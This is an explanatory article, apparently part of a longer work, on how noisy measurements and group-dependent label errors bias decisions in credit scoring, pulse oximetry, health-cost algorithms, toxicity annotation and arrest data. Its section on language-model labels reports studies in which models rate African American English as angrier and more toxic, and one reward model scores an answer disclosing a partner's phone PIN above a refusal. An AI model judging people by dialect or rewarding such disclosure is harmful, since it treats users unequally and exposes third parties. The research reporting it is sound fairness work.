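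A constant shift is fairly easy to correct if the model knows the group, because a separate intercept restores the missing point. Extra noise is harder to correct, because no formula can recover information that was never recorded. Suppose creditworthiness follows the same bell curve, with variance 1, in groups A and B, but the noise in their records has variance 0.25 in A and 1 in B. A lender that knows this shrinks its estimates towards the mean, multiplying each recorded distance from the mean by 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. It approves everyone whose estimate is at least one standard deviation above the mean, a threshold that 16% of each group truly meets.

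The lender approves 13% of A and 8% of B. Its true positive rate is 64% in A and 33% in B, and its false positive rate is between 3% and 4% in both. Few people in B can produce evidence strong enough to place them that far above the average, so noisy records hurt good applicants most when approval is hard to get. With a lenient standard, one standard deviation below the mean, the approval gap reverses. The lender approves 92% of B and 87% of A, and its false positive rate is 67% in B and 36% in A.

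### Credit scores

US mortgages appear to be such a case. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to data on property, lenders and demographics. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, in the two years after applying. For minority applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower than for others, and its R², the share of variation in default risk it explains, was 18% lower.

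The gap might have come from the scoring formula, which is not allowed to use race and might fit the majority best. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 features of the credit reports. They trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight. Neither approach changed the gap much. Separate models added little because the features predicted default in similar ways in both groups.

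Differences in credit files explained more of the gap. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and loan types together accounted for 46% of the AUC gap. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. First defaults may be harder to predict for minority applicants because their incomes are less stable. Lenders may also report missed payments differently for different groups, in which case some of the recorded labels would be wrong and features would not explain the whole gap.

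To estimate the effect of the noise, Blattner and Nelson fitted an economic model of how lenders combine the score with other information. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate of about 35% by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was acceptable. For low-income applicants, whose scores were also noisier, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also identify more bad risks. The approval figures depend on the model's bell-curve assumptions, so they are less reliable than the AUC comparison. Both rely on race inferred from names and addresses.

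Average scores also differ. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) found that Black adults have significantly lower credit scores by age 25 and that the difference persists throughout adulthood. The Minneapolis Fed's summary of that research, *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that repayment histories usually begin to diverge with small debts such as phone and utility bills. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that if average risk differs between groups, random noise alone can make people with the same score default at different rates in different groups. Noise could therefore explain a difference that analysts often take as evidence of a skewed score.

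### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring how much of each gets through. A blood sample from an artery gives a far more accurate value, so researchers can measure the oximeter's error directly. *The Silent Saboteur* recounts a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, which found that among patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

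Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the error to the lamps. Each lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin in the skin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. This shifts the light that reaches the blood towards longer wavelengths, which the device misreads as more oxygen. Manufacturers calibrate mostly on light-skinned volunteers, so the error affects people with darker skin.

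In pooled results from earlier studies, pulse oximeters read too high by an average of 1.16 percentage points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients (shift), and the standard deviation of the error was 4.48 and 3.80 points respectively (noise). If errors follow a bell curve, 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients with a reading of 94% have a true saturation below 88%. The figure for white patients would rise to 10% if they had only the larger shift and to 11% if they had only the larger noise, so the two matter about equally here. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of general wards in US veterans' hospitals, also found a larger average error and less consistent readings in Black patients.

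Race is a rough substitute for skin tone, which Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured with an instrument in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter from a National Health Service home-monitoring scheme on 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same true saturation, readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But when true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% ranged across models from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were rarer on dark skin. A constant upward shift in readings would cause more missed cases of low oxygen and fewer false alarms, but it can't explain why the AUC for detecting low oxygen also tended to fall as skin got darker.

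The industry's standard accuracy measure, the root mean square error, did not reveal this because it mostly reflects random error. US regulators proposed a limit on differences by skin tone in January 2025, but Martin and colleagues point out that it would still permit a difference of 1.5 points, the largest they observed. Devices can also read too low on average, as they did in the EquiOx study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco (American College of Cardiology, 2025). According to ConsultantLive's *Skin Pigmentation May Impact Capability of Pulse Oximeters*, the average underestimate in that study was smaller on darker skin, and the risk of an overestimate was greater.

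### Models that use oximeter readings

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, trained pairs of models on 163,396 sets of intensive-care measurements. The models in each pair differed only in whether they used the oximeter reading or the arterial blood sample. Where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the true positive rate for predicting death in hospital was 0.59 with the oximeter and 0.63 with the blood sample. Overall accuracy in these patients was higher with the oximeter, because most patients survive, so a model that underestimates risk is correct more often.

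The difference for Black patients as a group was not statistically significant. This may be because only 3.8% of them had dangerously low oxygen that the oximeter missed, compared with 2.8% of white patients, and because the models also used blood tests and other vital signs. So the study shows that misreadings cause the models to miss deaths, but not that they produce a measurable gap between racial groups in these models.

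The error can also reveal a patient's group, making the mismeasured feature a proxy feature as well. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell Black from white patients using oxygen saturation, heart rate and breathing rate, after matching the patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings of oxygen saturation and 0.60 with arterial readings. A flexible model might use the information about group to correct the readings for darker skin or to apply a group's average risk to individuals, and the AUC doesn't distinguish between these uses.

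The effect on treatment is less certain. Zhang (2025), in *Path-Specific Effects for Pulse-Oximetry Guided Decisions in Critical Care*, used causal methods on two large US hospital datasets to isolate the part of racial differences in ventilation that results from oximeter error. The error had little effect on how often patients received invasive ventilation. It had a larger effect on how long ventilation lasted, though the size of that effect differed between the datasets.

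## Where label errors concentrated in one group come from

A flawed oximeter reading causes a feature error if a model uses it to predict deaths, and a label error if a hospital uses it to define low oxygen and trains a model to predict low oxygen. The label error is harder to repair. Other features can partly make up for a flawed feature, but training rewards a model for reproducing its labels, including the errors.

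Label-noise bias can arise because an organisation records a convenient stand-in for the outcome, because human annotators misjudge some people more than others, or because institutions observe some groups more closely. Software that writes labels can also add errors.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use an algorithm to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need, automatically putting forward patients above the 97th percentile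 and asking doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Sicker people cost more to treat, but Black patients cost less than white patients who are equally sick. They cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty limits access to care even for insured patients like these, and that distrust of doctors, or discrimination by them, further reduces the care Black patients receive. So even if every recorded cost were accurate, the label would still understate need more for Black patients than for white ones.

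Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking the scores against costs would not have revealed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

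To see how much depended on the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Since the patients, features and training method were the same, the label accounts for the difference. The change had a price. Patients in the top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first model and 12.1% under the second. (The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off were equally ill. No retrained model achieved that.)

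Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is itself an imperfect label, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it counts. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health is wider than the recorded gap of one condition.

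### Annotators and dialect

For some tasks, human judgement is the only source of labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that paid online workers had labelled for toxic language. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and the label "abusive" in the second (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection misclassified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

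These figures don't prove that the labels are wrong. The false positive rates are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct, and a group with more positive labels tends to get more false positives even from the best possible model. The first collection also began with a search for 1,000 hate-speech terms, so it is not a fair sample of either dialect. Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

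Their experiment is better evidence. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of workers, with five workers per tweet in each set. The first set saw only the text. The experimenters told the second set the tweet's likely dialect and asked the third to consider the author's likely race.

| Judgements of tweets in African American English | Text only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
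| "Could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what workers knew about the author. These results don't show how many of the original labels were wrong. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

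Later work mostly supports the finding. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019, and that all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. The review also describes a 2022 study in which Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators would produce false positives for Black authors and false negatives for attacks on Black people.

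Besides prejudice, these errors can come from annotators' difficulty in judging one group's data. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), an annotator who worked without written criteria rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 and reported finding much of the African American English hard to understand. Two others, who had five hours of training with written criteria, rated theirs at 4 and 4.5, though one of them had studied the dialect before. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that even the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin.

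One set of results seems to conflict with this. In a large collection of social media comments described in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), white annotators gave an average hate-speech score of 0.07 and non-white annotators 0.03, a trivial difference on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3. But the scale already adjusts for each annotator's severity, which would remove much of any general difference between the groups. An average over all comments can also hide opposite reactions to particular ones.

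### Arrests and diagnoses

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record whether the police arrested the defendant again. Someone who reoffends and escapes arrest gets the same label as someone who never reoffends. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded reoffense rates will be 18% and 12%, although the true rate is 30% in both groups.

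Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that racial minorities in the US run a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. Researchers who validate risk tools have therefore often relied on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues examined this choice using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white.

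Within a state, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault. Much of this difference was between places, with lower arrest rates where a larger share of the offenders were Black. The police may put fewer resources into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Either way, the labels for these crimes would miss more Black offenders than white ones, and a model trained on them would tend to underestimate Black defendants' risk, the opposite of the usual worry. This result is far from general, because in a regression that adjusted for other details of the crimes, the estimated effect of race changed sign depending on which crimes were included. The data also omit unreported crimes.

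*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) infers a bias in the more familiar direction from the COMPAS data. Recorded reoffending differed by 12.4% to 19.0% between Black people and otherwise similar white people, depending on the method, and the article calls this a strong indication, though not proof, that biased arrests are responsible. The inference depends on how well the people were matched, because any unrecorded difference in circumstances or behaviour would also appear in the gap. The two findings need not conflict, because the COMPAS data come from Florida, which is not among the 16 states, and are not limited to violent crime.

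Medical records can similarly produce wrong labels, because an untested patient has no abnormal results and developers often label untested patients as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white visitors to two US emergency departments, matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. In the Boston hospital, which had 94,320 matched visits, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients, and complete blood counts for 63.0% and 61.3%. But they tested more Black patients (19.3%) than white patients (17.2%) for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The Michigan hospital showed the same pattern.

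If serious infections are equally common in both groups, the labels will miss more of them among Black patients. The excess is probably modest, since Black patients had only about 8% fewer cultures. Nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing what the missing tests would have found, and some of the extra tests on white patients may have been unnecessary. Without matching, the gap in blood count testing was 9 percentage points instead of 1.7. Matching on triage score could hide bias if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' complaints, but Chang and colleagues found similar results when they left the score out.

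### Labels written by language models

Researchers and companies now often use language models to label texts that people would once have labelled. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The test used 35 short texts, each written in both Standard American English and African American English with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about every version.

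| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The results for anger and toxicity are the clearest evidence of error, because the content had not changed. Professional tone is partly a matter of convention, so some people would defend a lower rating there, although Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for it.

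Names mattered much less than dialect. When only the first name in a short biography changed, models called people with typically Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often than people with typically white names, and hireable 3 points more often. Only 116 of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group gave a statistically significant difference. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models to avoid the best-known form of hiring discrimination. If so, an audit of names and hiring would miss the bias against dialect.

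The usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human labels, is unlikely to reveal the problem. If 20 of 200 sampled texts are in African American English, a 9-point increase in false alarms adds about two errors. And if the human annotators share the bias, the comparison will count the model's errors as correct.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but the models rated the African American English version less favourably. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together. Naming the dialect widened it further, unlike the effect this had on Sap's workers. The experiment is worth repeating on current models.

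Preference judgements, in which an annotator chooses the better of two answers, are another kind of label. Developers use them to train *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, so an error can spread to everything the chatbot writes. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and then on the same material after software had converted it into African American English. Every model scored the better answer higher less often after the conversion. The rate fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English but an answer that disclosed a PIN higher in the converted version.

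The conversion itself may explain part of the drop. All 17 models scored the converted answers lower than the originals. But Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 texts that originated in African American English against standard English translations by people. Nine models scored the African American English significantly higher, and only six the standard English. Since the original usually scored higher than the translation in both tests, some models may have been penalising awkward writing instead of dialect.

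In other languages, the direction of the error is less predictable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that language models used as judges often overestimate performance in languages with little training data. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages consistently scored a language tutor's answers higher than GPT-5.2 did on most criteria, and the gap was larger for Yoruba and Zulu. A correction that works for one language could therefore make the labels worse in another.

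### When more annotators help

In most datasets, each item's label is the majority vote of several annotators, which reduces mistakes. The table gives the probability that the majority is right if the annotators make mistakes independently.

| Chance that each annotator is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

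Suppose annotators are right about 80% of the time on standard English and 60% on African American English. Taking the majority of five votes improves the labels for both, but the gap in accuracy grows from 20 points to 26. Nearly closing the gap takes about a hundred votes. If annotators are right only 40% of the time, adding votes makes the labels less accurate. The tweets that Sap and colleagues studied mostly had between three and five votes.

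Adding more annotators does not correct mistakes they all share. If no annotator knows that a certain word is harmless in the dialect, they will all mislabel the tweets that contain it. Annotators can label 80% of a group's tweets correctly and still get nearly all of those tweets wrong. They therefore need to be accurate on each kind of text, not just on average.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove a condition under which majority voting succeeds. Call annotators competent if they are right with probability at least ½ + ε on every item in both groups, and let g be their share of the crowd. Even if everyone else is always wrong, the majority converges on the true labels as the crowd grows, provided that

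g > 1 / (1 + 2ε)

If competent annotators are right 80% of the time, ε is 0.3 and they must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. If they are right 60% of the time, they must make up more than 83%. Above these thresholds, the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels converges on the true difference, which is not necessarily zero. A weighted vote can succeed under weaker conditions because it gives accurate annotators more influence and reverses the votes of those who are usually wrong. But it needs a good estimate of each annotator's accuracy for each group, which usually requires some true labels.

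These results apply to large crowds, but in a small one, majority voting can magnify a bias that annotators share. Suppose each annotator calls a borderline comment toxic 55% of the time if it is in African American English and 45% of the time otherwise. A majority of five will call it toxic 59% and 41% of the time, which widens the gap from 10 points to about 19. Singer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap. When all the annotators lean the same way, that limit grows with the square root of their number. In their simulation with mostly competent annotators, voting amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 annotators and removed it as the number grew. Half the comments in one of their real datasets had four labels or fewer.

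A panel of language models would not solve this, because the models' mistakes are not independent. Of the 19 that Törnberg tested, 18 leaned the same way on toxicity.

### Errors and disagreements

Counting label errors requires a true label for each item. Whether a patient has an infection doesn't depend on who examines the record, but there may be no single answer to whether a comment is offensive. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) analysed 1,000 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators under 30 gave 5 to a remark that called women's studies dumb, while most of those aged 50 or over gave it 1. If the majority's answer were recorded as the true label, the minority's ratings would be counted as errors.

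Mehrotra and colleagues propose estimating each group's average rating separately. A language model can still misestimate that average, with larger errors for some groups. For annotators aged 50 or over, GPT-5.2's estimates of average offensiveness were off by more than 24 percentage points with each of three prompts. Combining the model's ratings with a limited number of human ratings, drawn more heavily from the groups it predicted worst, reduced this error to about 5 points.

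Disagreement among annotators is a poor measure of bias. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes groups of annotators who often disagreed but whose disagreements balanced out, and a few cases in which annotators agreed strongly but had a large bias.

With a clear labelling rule, some disagreements between annotators can have a right answer. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) discusses posts in which Black speakers use a racial slur among themselves without hostility, and which conservative annotators tend to rate as more racist. Those annotators are making an error if the rule is to judge whether the post would offend the people in that conversation, but they may be right if the rule is to judge whether it might offend anybody. If dialect is irrelevant under the rule, two versions of a sentence that differ only in dialect should get the same label. When they don't,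 at least one of the labels is wrong, though we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

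## How group-dependent label errors shift a model's decisions

A model trained on recorded labels learns how likely a person is to be labeled positive, rather than how likely they are to be positive. If labels are wrong more often in one group, applying the same threshold to everyone holds that group to a different standard.

### The new threshold

Let *p* be the true probability that a person in one group with certain features is positive. Suppose the data mislabel a share *a* of the group's true positives and a share *b* of its true negatives. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) describe label errors this way in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, with a separate pair of error rates for each group. They assume that errors are unrelated to the features within each group and true class, so a borderline good payer is no more likely to be mislabeled than an obvious one.

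A person can have a positive label either because they are positive and the label is right, or because they are negative and the label is wrong. Adding the two gives the recorded probability q:

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

With enough data, a flexible model that can tell the groups apart learns q for each of them. If its threshold is one half, it accepts people whose q is at least ½. Solving for p gives the standard it actually applies:

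p ≥ (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for flip rates that add up to less than 1. If the rates add up to more than 1, the people most likely to be positive are the least likely to have a positive label.

| Positives recorded as negative | Negatives recorded as positive | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
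| 10% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 |

Suppose loan officers marked 30% of group B's good payers as bad risks, as in Liao and Naghizadeh's labelling model, and made no other mistakes. The bank then refuses everyone in B whose true chance of repaying is between 50% and 71%, but approves applicants from A with the same chances. Errors in the other direction lower the threshold for a positive prediction. If annotators mark 30% of harmless tweets in one dialect as toxic, a classifier that recognises the dialect will flag tweets with as little as a 29% chance of being toxic.

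Equal flip rates in both directions leave the model's effective threshold unchanged only when that threshold is one half. If bad loans are expensive and the bank requires a 70% chance of repayment, flip rates of 20% in both directions raise the effective threshold to (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. If the bank requires only a 30% chance, the same flip rates lower it to 17%. So errors that favour neither class can still lead to unequal treatment if they occur in only one group.

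The effect on error rates depends on how many people lie between the old threshold and the new one. In the earlier example with three strengths of evidence, people in group A had a 77%, 67% or 14% chance of being positive, and people in group B had a 56%, 43% or 6% chance. The table shows how the true positive rates change if 30% of positives are labeled negative in the data.

| Group with the label errors | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B |
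|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 50% |
| B only | 80% | 0% |
| A only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 0% |

In B, even strong evidence now gives only a 39% chance of a positive label, so the model accepts nobody. When the errors are in A, the gap disappears, but only because the model misses more of A's positives. The last row shows that flipping only positive labels, at the same rate for everyone, can widen a gap from 30 points to 50 because people in B had lower probabilities to begin with.

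The ranking of people within a group doesn't change, because q rises with p. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which studies astronomical data, points out that a model needs only the right threshold once it has learned this ranking.

An AUC calculated within each group can therefore stay the same while many good applicants are denied loans. But the ranking between groups changes. Someone in B with a 70% chance of repaying has a recorded chance of 49% and now ranks below someone in A with a 50% chance.

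The same score also corresponds to different chances of repaying in the two groups. A score of 0.42 means a 42% chance in A but a 60% chance in B. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies this problem in terms of *group sufficiency*, the requirement that risk scores be equally well calibrated in every group.

### Clear-cut cases

Label errors are less likely to change decisions about people whose features leave little doubt about their true label. If someone is certain to repay, q is 1 − a, which is above one half when a is below 50%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Label Noise*. If the features determine everyone's true label, the ideal model makes no mistakes as long as both flip rates are below one half for every kind of person. If some cases are uncertain, every decision is guaranteed to stay the same only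 when the two flip rates are equal for each kind of person, though that rate may differ from one kind to another.

With more than two classes, a model can tolerate more label errors, because the wrong labels may be spread over several classes. Zhu and colleagues tested this on photographs in ten classes, where people had mislabeled 40% of the images. A simple linear model, using features from a network trained without labels, still classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. They estimated that the label errors had changed the best answer for at most 4% of images.

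That is less reassuring for loans or diagnoses, because many applicants are borderline and every error in a yes-or-no decision supports the same wrong answer. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculate that an ideal model with ten classes tolerates evenly spread errors in up to 90% of labels, but one with two classes tolerates them in only up to 50%.

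### Why trained models do worse

Unlike the ideal model, which has unlimited data, a real model learns from a finite sample. Even harmless-looking label errors make this harder, because they move every recorded probability closer to one half. If both flip rates are 30%, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a recorded probability of 0.66, and its distance from one half shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16. Under the worst-case bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive, the model then needs about six times as many examples (1/0.4²) for the same guarantee. If only group B has these errors, the model needs about six times as many examples from B, which is often the smaller group.

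A model may also memorise wrong labels. For example, a bank might copy its decision on the most similar past applicant. If officers marked 30% of group B's good payers as bad risks, this method will refuse about 30% of B's good payers, even those who are certain to repay. The ideal model would refuse no applicants who are certain to repay, because it averages over many similar applicants.

Large neural networks can behave like either. In simulations, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found that a network first learns the real pattern, then memorisation of the mislabelled examples gradually takes over. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 10% of the labels wrong. Penalising memorisation made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels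 while still fitting the correct ones, and accuracy on new images was highest at a penalty strength that had this effect.

Simple models memorise less, but wrong labels for one kind of person can cause mistakes for others. A model that separates the classes with a straight line can't change its answer for one kind of person without moving the line for everyone else. Natarajan and colleagues also cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that a broad class of *boosting* methods, which combine many weak rules, is ill-suited even to random label errors, though this doesn't mean that boosting will do badly on every dataset.

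Errors may also depend on the features, though the formula assumes they don't. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on simulated data and found that it tolerated evenly spread errors roughly up to the predicted limits. But when errors fell mostly on cases far from the true boundary between classes, accuracy dropped significantly even with 10% or 20% of labels wrong. If 10% of all labels are wrong and the errors all fall on 15% of the people, two thirds of those people's labels are wrong. Even an ideal model will then learn the wrong answer for them.

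### The Fault Lines benchmark

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared scattered and concentrated label errors on real records. They tested 22 models on 15 tabular datasets, from 2,220 credit files to 4 million census records. In some tests, they flipped between 5% and 50% of all labels at random. In others, they picked a subgroup in each dataset, such as people in poverty or patients of a certain age or race, and flipped labels within it at a rate of 30%, mainly in one direction. For hypertension, they changed positive labels to negative among the poor to imitate missed diagnoses. The subgroups made up 19% to 33% of the data, so by their calculation these flips affected only about 7% of all labels.

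The table gives their results for random flips, averaged across datasets.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 30–40% flipped | AUC, no flips | AUC, 30–40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | Boosted trees designed for noisy labels | 85.4% | 84.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 85.1% | 83.6% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| FT Transformer | Neural network with attention | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
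| ResNet | Neural network | 83.8% | 82.0% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| SVM | Linear model | 83.4% | 78.1% | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of performance in the leading models with up to 40% of labels flipped. This is weak evidence of no effect, since they used only 15 very different datasets, and CatBoost's AUC fell by 5 points. Still, accuracy held up well at these noise levels. It dropped significantly at 50%, where random flips leave no information in the labels.

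Targeted label flips did far more damage than the same number of random flips. Flipping about 7% of labels in a targeted way reduced ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average, roughly as much as flipping 30% to 40% at random. On the hypertension data, CatBoost's accuracy also fell faster under targeted flips than under random ones at the same overall rate.

The gaps between groups grew too. The gap in true positive rates increased by 0.216 on average, and the measure of equalized odds worsened by up to 0.348, depending on the model. The gap in positive predictions grew by up to 0.143. Results varied more for *predictive parity*, which requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in each group. It worsened by about 0.10 for some models and hardly changed for others. Jackson and colleagues chose the 30% rate to produce a clear signal, so these figures measure how models respond to label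 errors, not how inaccurate labels usually are.

A drop in AUC was a poor guide to whether the gaps had grown. For ResNet, AUC and the gaps both got worse on the voting and sepsis data. On the income and public health insurance data, the gaps grew substantially while AUC barely changed, and on the hospital mortality data, AUC fell sharply while the gaps stayed fairly stable. The threshold formula may explain part of this. The income and insurance datasets each have over a million rows, so a model can come close to the ideal case, in which rankings within a group stay the same and only the effective threshold moves. The mortality dataset has only 7,116 rows and few deaths. Sepsis is an exception because its AUC fell despite having over a million rows, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so false positive labels would greatly outnumber real ones.

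### Unemployment

Accuracy can be uninformative, as in the unemployment dataset, which has 1.3 million rows and a roughly 3% unemployment rate. The experimenters chose a subgroup by race that made up 23% of the data and changed some of its labels, mostly from negative to positive (unemployed). If the subgroup's true unemployment rate was also about 3%, flipping 30% of its negative labels would raise its recorded rate to about 32%.

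Accuracy stayed at about 97% throughout, but the disparities grew. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, went from measured disparities of about 0.16 to a gap in true positive rates of about 0.79. For a basic neural network, the gap in predictive parity grew by 700%.

A model that predicted nobody was unemployed would also be about 97% accurate, so accuracy is a very poor measure of how well a model finds the unemployed. Under the formula, the effective threshold in the subgroup falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Few people have a true probability between those values, so few decisions change. But if many of the truly unemployed are among those few, the subgroup's true positive rate rises a lot while the rate for everyone else stays the same, which may explain why the gap can grow so much. Whether this helps or harms the subgroup depends on whether a positive prediction leads to support or to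 a rejected application.

The formula alone can't explain the largest changes. Label Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error, started with a gap of at most 0.013, which then grew by about 0.9. Two transformer models had almost no gap with correct labels and moderate disparities afterwards. However, a model that never predicts unemployment also has a near-zero gap on this dataset, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs well.

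### Differences between models

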